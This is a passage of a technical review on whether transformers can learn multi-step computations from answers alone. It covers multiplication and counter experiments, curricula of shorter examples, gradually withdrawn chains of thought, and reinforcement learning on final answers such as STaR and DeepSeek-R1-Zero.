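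But the experiment hides very little of the multi-step process. In random rows, about seven cells in eight show a pattern that Gray didn't withhold, and the network is given the correct value of each of those cells at all four steps. The training procedure also supplies the repetition by running the same network once per row and passing the result on. The network has to infer only one table entry, from its effect a row later. A test for hidden steps would supply only the first and last rows, and Gray reports no such run.

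His second task comes closer to answers-only data. The network receives numbers such as 12, 10, 1 and 7 and has to name two operators that connect them, here XOR and OR, because (12 XOR 10) OR 1 = 7. Training left out one pair of operators, although each operator appeared in other pairs. In the main version, the network also wrote out the intermediate results. In the four cases that Gray analysed in detail, it got between 28% and 73% of questions about the missing pair right. A version that learned to give only the operators' names had some success too, but much less, with between 6% and 33% right.

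### Multiplying four-digit numbers

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the last digit first. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 didn't help, and a network with 12 layers did no better. Accuracy on the training examples was also about 1%, so the network hadn't even memorised them, and grokking starts only after memorisation.

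Long multiplication shows which digits are hard. One of the training examples is 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965:

| Place, from the right | Digit products | Sum with carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3×5, 1×1 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 3×5, 3×1, 1×0 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 8×5, 3×1, 3×0, 1×5 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 8×1, 3×0, 3×5 | 27 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×0, 3×5 | 17 | 7 |
| 7 | 8×5 | 41 | 1 |
| 8 | | 4 | 4 |

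The last digit of the product (place 1) depends on two input digits, the next on four and the one after that on six. Each digit from the fourth place on depends on all eight input digits, because every earlier product can affect the carry. The directly trained network quickly learned places 1 and 2, as well as place 8, which can often be found from a rough estimate of the product. It learned place 3 later and never learned places 4 to 7.

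Bai and colleagues call these connections long-range dependencies and argue that gradient descent gets stuck in a solution that lacks them. They changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the directly trained network, some input digits that should have affected the middle of the answer did not. A linear probe for the sums in the table's third column also had a much larger error.

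For comparison, the researchers used a network of the same size that had been trained with written working, which was gradually removed (the next section covers this method). It got 100% of the answers right. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed. Two layers are therefore enough for the task, but training on answers alone didn't find a solution.

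Bai and colleagues propose a repair that adds an auxiliary target, an extra quantity the network must predict during training. At each digit of the answer, part of the second layer had to predict the sum with carry, which for the example above is 5, 16, 19, 49 and so on. The total loss was the ordinary loss on the answer plus a multiple of the squared error on these sums. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99%.

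The sums are intermediate results of the multiplication, so the experiment by Bai and colleagues shows that a network can learn from a few well-chosen intermediate values. They present this as success without a chain of thought, and the network indeed never writes out or reads any steps. But the result for training on answers alone is still the 1%.

Wei disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and processing all positions at once. He instead puts the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid. Each step moves values diagonally and passes carries to the next cell, so every cell depends only on its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers of two to six bits and then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in the test samples.

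That supports Wei's claim that the layout matters, but his network gets a lot of help. The starting grid already contains the digit products, and the network is trained on the correct next grid at every step rather than on the answer alone.

A result that Wei cites from Luyu Qiu and colleagues is more relevant to answers-only training. According to Wei, they raised accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9% by combining changes such as reversing the order of the answer's digits, using more layers, starting with shorter numbers and balancing the examples. Bai and colleagues themselves mention a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning on multiplication. The 1% is therefore the result of one training set-up, not a limit on what transformers can learn.

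### Running targets in small transformers

*Ceiling of a Task*, by He and colleagues, measured how many rearrangements a transformer can track in one pass. Training normally gave the network the correct running result at every position, but the paper also reports runs in which the final answer was the only target. Networks in those runs learned nothing on any of the four tracking tasks, at any length from eight symbols up. Their average accuracy stayed within 0.12 percentage points of guessing, and adding filler tokens before the answer made no difference.

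One of the four tasks is to add numbers modulo 60. A transformer learns to add eight numbers when it has running targets, so depth can't explain why it fails when trained on answers alone. The task differs from two-number modular addition only in having six more numbers, which seems to be enough to make answers-only training fail with this set-up.

On parity, the answers-only runs averaged 66% accuracy for eight bits and 50% for longer inputs. The 66% may reflect one successful run, since most settings in the study had three runs, and one perfect run plus two that only guessed would average about 67%. With running targets, 15 of 18 runs reached at least 99.7%, at lengths from eight to 256 bits, and the other three stayed at 50%. These networks still answered in a single pass without reading back a running result, so the extra targets changed only what they learned during training.

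He and colleagues further examined a parity hidden in one of the other tasks. Any rearrangement of five objects takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the parity of a series of rearrangements depends on whether it contains an even or odd number of odd ones. Networks trained to predict only the parity of the final result had accuracies between 48% and 50%, and between 46% and 51% after twenty times the usual number of updates. When the targets included the running arrangement, many networks learned the parity on their own, including those in all eight runs at a length of 128.

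The likely reason is that running targets include easy examples. The target at the first position depends on one input symbol, the target at the second on two, and so on, so the network can learn to handle two symbols before it has to handle 128. A network trained only on the final answer has no easier cases to learn first, much like with the hidden parity in the previous section.

### What separates the successes from the failures

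The strongest evidence comes from experiments that keep the task and the type of network fixed and change only whether the targets include intermediate values:

| Task | Source | Answers alone | With intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two four-digit numbers | Bai and colleagues | about 1% | 99% |
| Sum of eight numbers modulo 60 | He and colleagues | guessing | solved |
| Parity | He and colleagues | 66% at 8 bits, then 50% | at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs |
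| Naming a withheld pair of operators | Gray | 6% to 33% | 28% to 73% |

The size of the network doesn't explain these differences. Twelve layers failed at multiplication where two succeeded with the extra targets.

A better predictor is how much of the input the network must combine before it can learn anything useful from a target. Modular addition combines two numbers, and a two-step question consists of an entity and two relations. The withheld automaton entry appears one row later in a cell that depends on five cells. In multiplication, the network learned the digits that depend on two, four and six input digits and failed on those that need all eight, except the leading digit, which it could estimate. This is similar to the globality degree described in the previous section.

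It also helps if the parts of a computation appear elsewhere in the training data. Wang and colleagues' network had learned every fact as a separate question, but it could combine only facts that had appeared in other two-step questions. Gray's operators all appeared in other pairs. The answers-only runs on parity and on sums modulo 60 had no such help, because all their training examples were full length.

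The evidence for this pattern comes from a handful of tasks and mostly small transformers, and the experiments also differ in training length and data. Grokking took more than 1,000 passes through a limited set of examples. Bai and colleagues stopped at 60 passes, and most of He and colleagues' networks trained for between 6,000 and 16,000 updates on randomly drawn inputs. Longer training might fix some of the failures, but repetition alone is evidently not enough. There are only 256 eight-bit inputs, so if the answers-only parity runs had the usual 6,000 updates, each input appeared about 6,000 times, and the runs still averaged only 66%.

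The type of network also matters. The transformers that succeeded here on answers alone had to learn at most two dependent steps, but Ebrahimi and colleagues' LSTM learned up to ten steps of the counter from final states alone. An LSTM is built to make one update per symbol, so it only had to learn what the update does.

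## Help from shorter examples and from working later withdrawn

Transformers often fail to learn a multi-step computation from answers alone, even when a small network could perform it. Training can sometimes succeed if the data include easier examples, or if they show the working at first and leave it out later. With either method, the trained network still answers in a single pass.

### Answers to shorter inputs

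The counter's eight-symbol example hides seven states, but shorter examples can reveal them:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1 |

Each row is an ordinary answers-only example, but the answers in the first four rows are the hidden states after steps 1 to 4 of the last row. The training set doesn't have to contain these exact inputs. A learner that can handle every two-symbol input can already compute the state after the first two symbols of any longer input, so it only has to learn one more update from a three-symbol example.

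In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove how much this can help on a harder task. In their illustration, the learner is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is asked what day John plays. The learner has to supply the fact that quarterbacks play football, which isn't in the text.

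The formal version has N items and k rounds. In each round, a hidden table π sends the current item to another item, and then a table σ given in the input sends it on again. The tables never send two items to the same place. Starting from item x, the answer is

σₖ(πₖ(… σ₂(π₂(σ₁(π₁(x)))) …))

The learner has to work out the hidden tables, which are the same in every example. With five items and 16 rounds, there are 120¹⁶ possible sets of tables. By the counting argument for finite classes, about 8,100 answers are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence, if computing time doesn't matter.

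Finding the tables is hard for the same reason as finding a hidden parity. A guess with 15 of the 16 hidden tables correct and the remaining one filled in at random is right one time in five on average, which is no better than chance. Once the guess sends an item to the wrong place, the later rounds never bring it back, because they always send different items to different places. Wang and colleagues prove that when every training example runs through all k rounds, a learner working from averages needs a number of queries, or a degree of accuracy in the replies, that grows like N to a power proportional to k.

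Shorter examples remove the need for resources that grow exponentially with the number of rounds. An example with a single round has the answer σ(π(x)), and since σ is in the input, one entry of the hidden table π can be worked out from the answer. Wang and colleagues use examples of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to k rounds, starting at any round. Their transformer has log₂ k + 1 layers, or five for 16 rounds. In the first stage of training, the first layer learns the hidden tables from single rounds. In the second stage, the next layer learns to join two neighbouring rounds, and each further layer joins two neighbouring stretches of the length handled by the layer before, as in the pairing tree for automata. The proof requires on the order of k⁴N⁶ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies this number by 16, whereas it would square a number that grew exponentially.

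Wang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for training on all the lengths at once, so the stages are unnecessary. The layers still learn in order, because a layer gets no useful gradient until the layer below it has learned something.

Both proofs use a much simplified network. It has only attention layers, and Wang and colleagues fix in advance the part of each layer that determines what attention copies, so the network learns only where to copy from and how to read off the answer. They also tested a standard transformer, with the number of rounds stated at the start of the input. It learned four rounds from 100,000 examples that mixed one, two and four rounds, but failed when trained only on four-round examples.

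### Tasks without useful short examples

Short examples help when their answers are values that the longer computation passes through. Many processes don't expose these values. A cipher, for instance, runs a fixed number of rounds, so someone who collects messages and ciphertexts never sees the result after only three rounds. If the counter reported only whether its final state was 0, short examples would show when a hidden state was 0 but wouldn't distinguish 1 from 2.

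In the parity problem with 12 relevant positions among 25, inputs with few ones would act as short examples, since each answer depends on only a few positions. But only about one random input in 13,000 has three ones or fewer, so the data can lack easy cases even when the task has them.

Training on mixed lengths can fail even when the structure is right, as it did for the transformer that Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on the three-state counter. The theorem shows only that a suitable mixture can make gradient descent succeed on one family of tasks with a specially prepared network, so it doesn't guarantee success for ordinary transformers.

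### Distilling the working into internal states

When short examples don't help, showing the network the working might, even if the final network is not supposed to write it. To test this, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher network to write out the steps of long multiplication. The teacher was a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and it produces an internal state in every layer for every token it writes. The researchers kept one state per layer, running diagonally from the lowest layer at the first token of the working to the top layer near the end.

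The rest of the training had three parts:

1. A second network, the student, learned to give the answer from the question and the teacher's selected states.
2. A third network, the emulator, learned to predict those states from the question alone.
3. The researchers connected the emulator to the student and trained the pair on questions and answers, without any working.

With this method, the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time, compared with 2% after direct training. The 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached 97% on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones. Deng and colleagues suggested that the smaller network might have too few layers for the intermediate calculations.

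They also applied the method to school word problems. At first, they could translate the emulator's predictions back into words that resembled the teacher's steps. After the third part of the training, they no longer could, although accuracy on validation problems had risen from 9.4% to 21.9% with GPT-2 Medium. A network that starts from a known procedure can evidently depart from it once training rewards only the answer.

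### Removing the working one token at a time

A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) replaced the three networks with one. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, they first train a network to write its working and then remove the working from the training examples bit by bit, starting at the beginning. For 12 × 34, which is 48 + 360 = 408, the examples look like this, with the digits of every number reversed:

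| Stage | Input | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | | 8 0 4 |

Each stage continues training the network from the previous stage's weights, so the network only has to make up for the token just removed.

Each removal changes the loss abruptly, which made training unstable. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, keeps running averages of past gradients, and these become misleading when the target changes. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the averages after every removal. They also removed a few more tokens than scheduled about 2% of the time, to make the move to the next stage less abrupt. Leaving out either measure gave worse results on seven-digit numbers, as did removing tokens twice as fast or from the end.

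GPT-2 Small, the network that had managed only 10% on five-digit numbers with distillation, now did much better:

| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Direct training | Working withdrawn | Working written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 99% | 100% |

Twelve layers are therefore enough for five-digit and even nine-digit multiplication, so a shortage of layers did not cause the earlier failure. On nine-digit numbers, the final network answered 11 times faster than one that wrote out its working.

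The method reached its limit at 11 digits, where the network couldn't learn to do every step without writing it out. A version that still wrote some of the steps got more than 70% right and was four times as fast as writing them all. Gains on school word problems were smaller and uneven. Withdrawing the working raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, an open language model, from 38% to 51%, but raised that of another model, Phi-3, only from 28% to 31%. With written working, Mistral 7B reached 68% and Phi-3 reached 74%.

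A model with two billion parameters, mentioned in the 2023 paper, reached about 90% on five-digit multiplication without writing steps, after a curriculum of 50 million examples. GPT-2 Small has about a seventeenth as many parameters and was trained on 808,000 examples. Training with working that was later withdrawn therefore took far less data and computation here, but other training could apparently come close to the same result.

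### Counters over 15 to 25 steps

Multiplication combines many operations, so it is hard to tell which ones cause trouble. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simpler machines: counters with various moduli and rearrangements of three objects, over 15, 20 and 25 steps. For each setting, they trained 30 times from different random starts and counted a run as a success if it got more than 95% of final states right on new inputs.

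The main networks had four layers, far fewer than the tasks had steps. Direct training failed on these tasks, but training on the working succeeded. Withdrawing the working often produced networks that answered in a single pass, including on the rearrangements, where the order of the updates matters. Each run either learned the task well or stayed near chance, so Tsilivis and colleagues report how many runs succeeded rather than an average accuracy.

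They compared three ways of withdrawing the states. In the running example, the full working is 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, and after three removals or at the matching stage the network sees:

| Method | States still written at stage 4 |
|---|---|
| Remove from the start | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Remove from the end | 1, 0, 2, 2, 1 |
| Widen the gaps | 2, 1 (after steps 4 and 8) |

In a comparison on counters with moduli 3, 5 and 7, removing the working from the start succeeded about a third of the time, and removing it from the end never did. Tsilivis and colleagues think the difference comes from where the network has to combine several symbols, which is the difficult step. With removal from the start, this always happens at the first position after the input. With removal from the end, the position changes at every stage, so the network has to keep learning the same step in a new place.

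Removing states from the start of the working is also much like training on short inputs. At stage 4, the first state the network writes is 2, which is the answer to the four-symbol input 1, 2, 2, 0. At stage 5, it is the answer to the first five symbols. The first written state therefore takes one more update to compute at each stage, although the input keeps its full length.

### Capacity without a route to it

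These successes rule out the possibility that direct training failed because the network was too small. A network with the same layers and number of parameters can compute the right answers.

Overfitting can't explain the failure either. Tsilivis and colleagues drew new random sequences for every update, for a total of 6.4 million in each counter run. With three symbols and 25 steps there are about 850 billion possible inputs, far too many to memorise. Parameters with a much lower loss existed, but training on the final states didn't find them, so the failure was one of search. The same reasoning applies to the two-layer multiplication network of Bai and colleagues, which succeeded when trained with working that was later withdrawn and failed when trained without any.

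But these results don't show that answers alone would have been enough. Every successful network had seen the working, and removing it from later examples doesn't erase what the network learned from it. A different training method might find the same parameters using only the answers to full-length examples, or there might be no practical way to do so. Many theorists believe there is no practical way for noisy parity.

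### Width, depth and prime numbers

When Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks to absorb 25 written steps on the counter with modulus 7, extra width helped more than extra depth. They compared networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers, keeping the total number of parameters roughly equal, at 5, 12 or 20 million, by making the deeper networks narrower. The 25-layer networks did poorly even though they had enough layers to carry out one step in each. On some counters, training succeeded with a single layer.

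This suggests that the networks combine many updates in parallel, as the shallow shortcuts for automata do. The evidence is indirect, because success rates don't show what a network computes. The 25-layer networks also had fewer attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer), and Tsilivis and colleagues found that having more heads alone improved the chances of success.

Unexpectedly, success rates dropped when the modulus was prime, and making the networks wider didn't remove the gap. At 25 steps, for example, counters with moduli 11 and 13 were harder to learn when the working was later withdrawn than those with moduli 14, 15 and 16.

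Tsilivis and colleagues offer an explanation based on the Chinese remainder theorem. With modulus 12, adding 7 and 8 gives 3. A network can get the same result from two smaller sums:

| | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Remainder after division by 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each number from 0 to 11 has a unique pair of remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, only 3 leaves remainders 0 and 3. The network can therefore count modulo 3 and modulo 4 in parallel and combine the results at the end. A modulus of 11 can't be split this way. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the width needed for such a transformer grows with the sum of the modulus's prime-power factors, which is 3 + 4 = 7 for modulus 12 and 11 for modulus 11. The number of layers grows only as log T. They conjecture that the smaller solution is also easier to learn.

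The conjecture doesn't fit all their results. Modulus 16 was easier than modulus 13, even though 16 is a power of a single prime, so it can't be split either, and the construction needs more width for it. The construction also needs fewer than 100 units for any of these counters, and the narrowest networks in this comparison had 256, so the counters with prime moduli weren't too large to fit.

### Inputs unlike those in training

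Networks that had internalized the working were less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Every symbol was equally likely in training, but Tsilivis and colleagues also ran a test in which large symbols were more common. With modulus 3, the inputs to a 25-step counter add up to about 25 in training and about 40 in this test. Fewer than one training input in a thousand reaches 40.

Networks that wrote out their working lost little or no accuracy on these unusual inputs. Networks trained by withdrawing the working often did badly on them, even when they scored nearly 100% on ordinary inputs. In two runs that the paper shows in detail, accuracy on the unusual inputs fell as training removed more of the states. Deeper networks did better on parity but not with modulus 3 or 5.

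A network that adds up all the symbols and has learned the remainders only for common totals would fail in this way. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. A network that writes every state only adds two small numbers at a time, and every combination comes up constantly in training. Once the states are gone, it has to find the remainder for many symbols at once, and evenly distributed inputs may not teach it to do this for every total. Their strict definition of internalisation requires the fast network to match the slow one on all inputs, so these networks hadn't fully achieved it.

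A network can generalize much further beyond its training data if it keeps writing out its working. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a transformer that wrote out every step of a program's execution handled runs up to 60 times longer than those in training.

### A proof for hidden parity

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that withdrawing the written working can succeed on the hidden parity problem, which is hard for any learner that sees only answers and relies on averages. The working consists of running parities. If the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 7, z₁ is the bit at position 2, z₂ is the parity of the bits at 2 and 5, and z₃ is the parity of all three, which is the answer.

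Their one-layer transformer computes each output from a weighted sum of the bits it can see. A fixed zigzag function then turns the sum into the output. This function is 0 at every even whole number and 1 at every odd one, with straight lines in between. To give the right parity in a single pass, the network therefore needs a weight of 1 or −1 at each relevant position and 0 everywhere else. Training starts with zero weights at the position that will eventually give the answer, which is the last position of the input:

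| Phase | Working in the examples | Target at the last input position | Weights there after the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁, z₂, z₃ | z₁ | −1 at position 2 |
| 2 | z₂, z₃ | z₂ | −1 at positions 2 and 5 |
| 3 | z₃ | z₃ | −1 at positions 2, 5 and 7 |

In phase 1, the later positions also learn to produce z₂ from z₁ and the bit at position 5, and z₃ from z₂ and the bit at position 7. By the end of this phase, the network can write out the whole chain. Phase 2 removes z₁, so the last input position must now produce z₂ directly. It already has the right weight for position 2 and lacks only the weight for position 5.

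Finding one missing position is easy because a single bit correlates with the network's remaining error. Tsilivis and colleagues show that, throughout a phase, the loss behaves like that of an ordinary linear regression predicting the missing bit from the input, which gradient descent solves quickly. For d input bits, each phase takes a number of updates proportional to d and a number of examples on the order of d³, up to a logarithmic factor. With 12 relevant positions among 25, the learner searches for one position at a time, 12 times, instead of choosing the right set from 5.2 million possibilities.

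The weights that produce the final answer never take the written working as input. The working helps train them only through their targets, which involve one more position in each phase. The proof therefore resembles the one for short examples, but someone who already knows the hidden positions has to supply the targets.

The network also gets a lot of help. The zigzag function already computes parity, so training only has to find the relevant positions. The attention weights ignore the content of the input, and the algorithm rounds all weights to whole numbers after each phase. Rounding seems to matter little, since an experiment with nine relevant positions among 20 succeeded without it. The built-in parity function matters more. The theorem guarantees correct answers on every input, unlike the experiments with counters, and Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to those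 networks having to learn arithmetic as well.

### One mixture in place of a schedule

A staged schedule must specify when to remove each step, and poor timing can ruin training. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore tried mixing all the stages together from the start.

The first experiment trained an ordinary two-layer network on the parity of 12 bits among 25, with 10% of the answers flipped. The network received the 25 bits and up to 11 running parities as extra inputs, with random bits replacing any that were missing. Testing used only the part of the network that reads the original 25 bits. Direct training failed, but removing the extra inputs in stages worked, as did training on a random mixture of all the stages.

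The mixture also worked for transformers on counters. Each example included a marker for the length of the answer, which indicated whether to write all the states, some of them or only the last. The same trained network could then answer at once or write out the full chain. When it wrote the full chain, it did better on the unusual inputs than a network trained in stages, which could no longer write the chain.

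Tsilivis and colleagues connect these results to positive distribution shift, an idea that Marko Medvedev and colleagues introduced in 2026. Learning theory usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. Under a positive distribution shift, the training examples come from a different source that makes the rule easier to learn, while the test examples still come from the original one. Medvedev and colleagues conjecture that a single well-chosen source can generally replace a curriculum.

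In its original form, the idea changes only which inputs appear, and each input is still paired with only its answer. For example, parity inputs can be chosen to contain few 1s without knowing which positions are relevant. The mixtures of Tsilivis and colleagues fit this definition only loosely because they add running parities or written states, which only someone who knows the hidden rule can provide.

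## Rewarding the final answer while the learner writes its own steps

Removing worked steps during training helps only if someone has those steps. When the data contain only inputs and answers, the learner can write its own attempts at the missing steps, and training can favour the attempts that reach the correct answer. The network can then use the extra sequential computation that written steps provide instead of having to answer in a single pass.

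### A sum over chains

The unseen working can be treated as a hidden variable, a quantity that influences the data without appearing in them. A network that writes before it answers may reach the same answer by many different chains, and the probability of the answer is the sum of their probabilities:

p(answer | input) = Σ p(chain | input), over all chains that end in that answer

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, train a language model to make the logarithm of this sum as large as possible. Suppose a network runs the counter modulo 3 on the input 1, 2, 2, for which the right answer is 2, and writes chains with these probabilities:

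| Chain | Probability | Share of the successful chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 (the true states) | 6% | 60% |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3% | 30% |
| Other chains ending in 2 | 1% | 10% |
| Chains ending in 0 or 1 | 90% | none |

The right answer has a probability p of 10%. Chains of thousands of tokens would produce too many terms to add up, but Phan and colleagues show that the gradient is an average over the successful chains, weighted by the shares in the last column. A learner can therefore sample chains, discard those with a wrong answer and train on the rest as if they were worked examples. Finding a successful chain takes 1/p attempts on average, or ten here. The learner also keeps the chain 1, 1, 2, although it contains two wrong updates that cancel out.

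Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is p, the probability of a right answer. The gradient of p points in the same direction as the gradient of log p but is p times as large. Other things being equal, a question the network gets right once in a thousand attempts therefore has a hundredth of the influence of one it gets right once in ten.

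### Self-training on successful chains

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this idea, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", built on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The model sees a few worked examples in its prompt, then writes steps and an answer for every training question. The researchers keep the attempts with the right answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and use the improved model to write the next round of attempts.

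The loop stalls when the model can't solve any new questions, because failed attempts add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint for each question it had failed and asked it to write steps leading to that answer. They then trained it on those steps with the hint removed.

| Method | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) |
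|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Direct training | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On addition of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, against 76.3% for direct training. Without hints, the model did badly on sums of n digits until it could handle n − 1. The model had to start with some ability, and the smaller GPT-2 had too little for the loop to work even on arithmetic.

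Phan and colleagues point out that STaR gives too little weight to hard questions when the hints fail. Their method stores the last successful chain for each question and reuses it until a new attempt succeeds. It beat both STaR and training on solutions written by people, so the learner's own working can be more useful to it than someone else's.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and trained it further without worked solutions. In a short prompt, they asked it to reason before answering. A program then compared its maths answers with the correct ones or ran its code on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the required format, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

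Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. The algorithm, called GRPO, compares an attempt only with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ignoring the format reward, if 8 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.26, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

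After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0%, the figure DeepSeek first published, instead of 77.9%.) During training, the model wrote longer responses and more often checked earlier steps or tried another approach. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often.

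Chains found this way can then serve as worked examples for other models. *Brief analysis* reports that smaller models trained on the larger model's reasoning did better than they would have with the same reinforcement learning.

### When correct chains are rare

Suppose a network gets each step right with probability one half, and a chain earns a reward only if every step is right. A two-step chain succeeds once in four attempts on average, and a ten-step chain once in 1,024. With 16 attempts per question, at least one succeeds 99% of the time for two steps, but only 1.6% of the time for ten. When all 16 fail, none scores above the average, so the question contributes no training signal.

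Yes-or-no answers create a different problem, because chains with wrong steps often end in the right answer. If the ten steps are running parities, each wrong update flips the result, so any chain with an even number of wrong updates gives the right answer. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong updates, 512 are rewarded, but only one of those has no errors. With two steps, two of the four patterns are rewarded, and one of those has no errors.

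Zelikman and colleagues say their method is limited on questions where a lucky guess is likely. Sampling more varied attempts made this problem worse because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, the model's written steps gradually became meaningless, and the model stopped improving.

Letting the learner write its own steps gives it no new information about the hidden process, because anyone who has the right answers can compute the rewards. The learner is still learning from answers alone, so the hardness theorem of Joshi and colleagues, which covers every fast method, applies here too. If training on these rewards succeeds on a long computation, the learner must have been helped by easier questions, a task that isn't among the hardest, or information already in the network.

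### A proof about following a chain

In a proof from January 2026, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, show how much easier questions can matter. Their task has two separate chains of numbers, such as

4 → 9 → 1 → 7 → 3 and 2 → 10 → 6 → 8 → 5

The input lists the links in any order, followed by a starting number, say 9. The network has to output the last number of the chain that contains 9, which is 3. It writes one number at a time, and the run ends as soon as it writes either 3 or 5. It gets a reward if that number is 3. Assuming the usual conjecture about circuits, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the last number of a long chain in a single pass.

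The proof compares two kinds of training data for chains of length n. If a fixed share of the examples start within a few steps of the end, the network learns to move to the next number in the chain with probability at least 1 − ε, after a time that grows like n²/ε². This holds from any starting point, even one further from the end than any in training. If every example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the network's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

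A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that at each step the network follows the chain with probability one half and otherwise jumps somewhere at random, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. It then answers correctly 62.5% of the time if it starts two steps from the end, and 50.05% of the time if it starts ten steps away. Telling 62.5% from guessing takes a few dozen attempts, while telling 50.05% from guessing takes on the order of a million. Following the chain slightly more often changes the reward a lot when the network starts near the end, but hardly at all when it starts far away. Because the network uses the same rule at every number, what it learns near the end also works further back.

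The proof needs strong assumptions. The transformer has one layer and a simplified form of attention. Training changes only the attention weights and uses exact averages instead of samples. The network treats all numbers alike at the start, and it may write only numbers from the chains and never the same one twice in a row. It must also start with a slight bias towards moving forwards rather than backwards, which stands in for pretraining. The theorem for easy examples also requires all the other examples to be hard, with none of intermediate difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this requirement comes from their method of proof.

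They relaxed most of these assumptions in experiments. One-layer networks that started from small random weights, with no pretraining at all, learned the task from rewards for the final answer:

| Length of each chain | Right answers | Answers reached by following the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

Networks trained only on starting points up to four steps from the end also solved every test example that needed up to 11 steps.

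For a more realistic test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on systems of equations in which variables depend on one another. Training only on the hardest problems, level 15, gave 52.9% accuracy at that level. An even mixture of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture of levels 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. Easy examples still helped when the researchers fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training, but very easy examples alone were not enough. The paper describes training on hard problems alone as a complete failure to generalise, which seems too strong for a model that gets about half of them right.

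Easy examples played a similar role in direct training, but the network needed enough layers to join the steps together. When it writes its own steps, it only has to learn one step that it can repeat.

### What pretraining had already supplied

Guo and colleagues present R1-Zero as evidence that a model can develop reasoning by itself if given the right incentives. *SRPO* (2025), a report on another large reinforcement-learning run, supports this. Its model showed little checking or reflection early in training and clear signs of both later.

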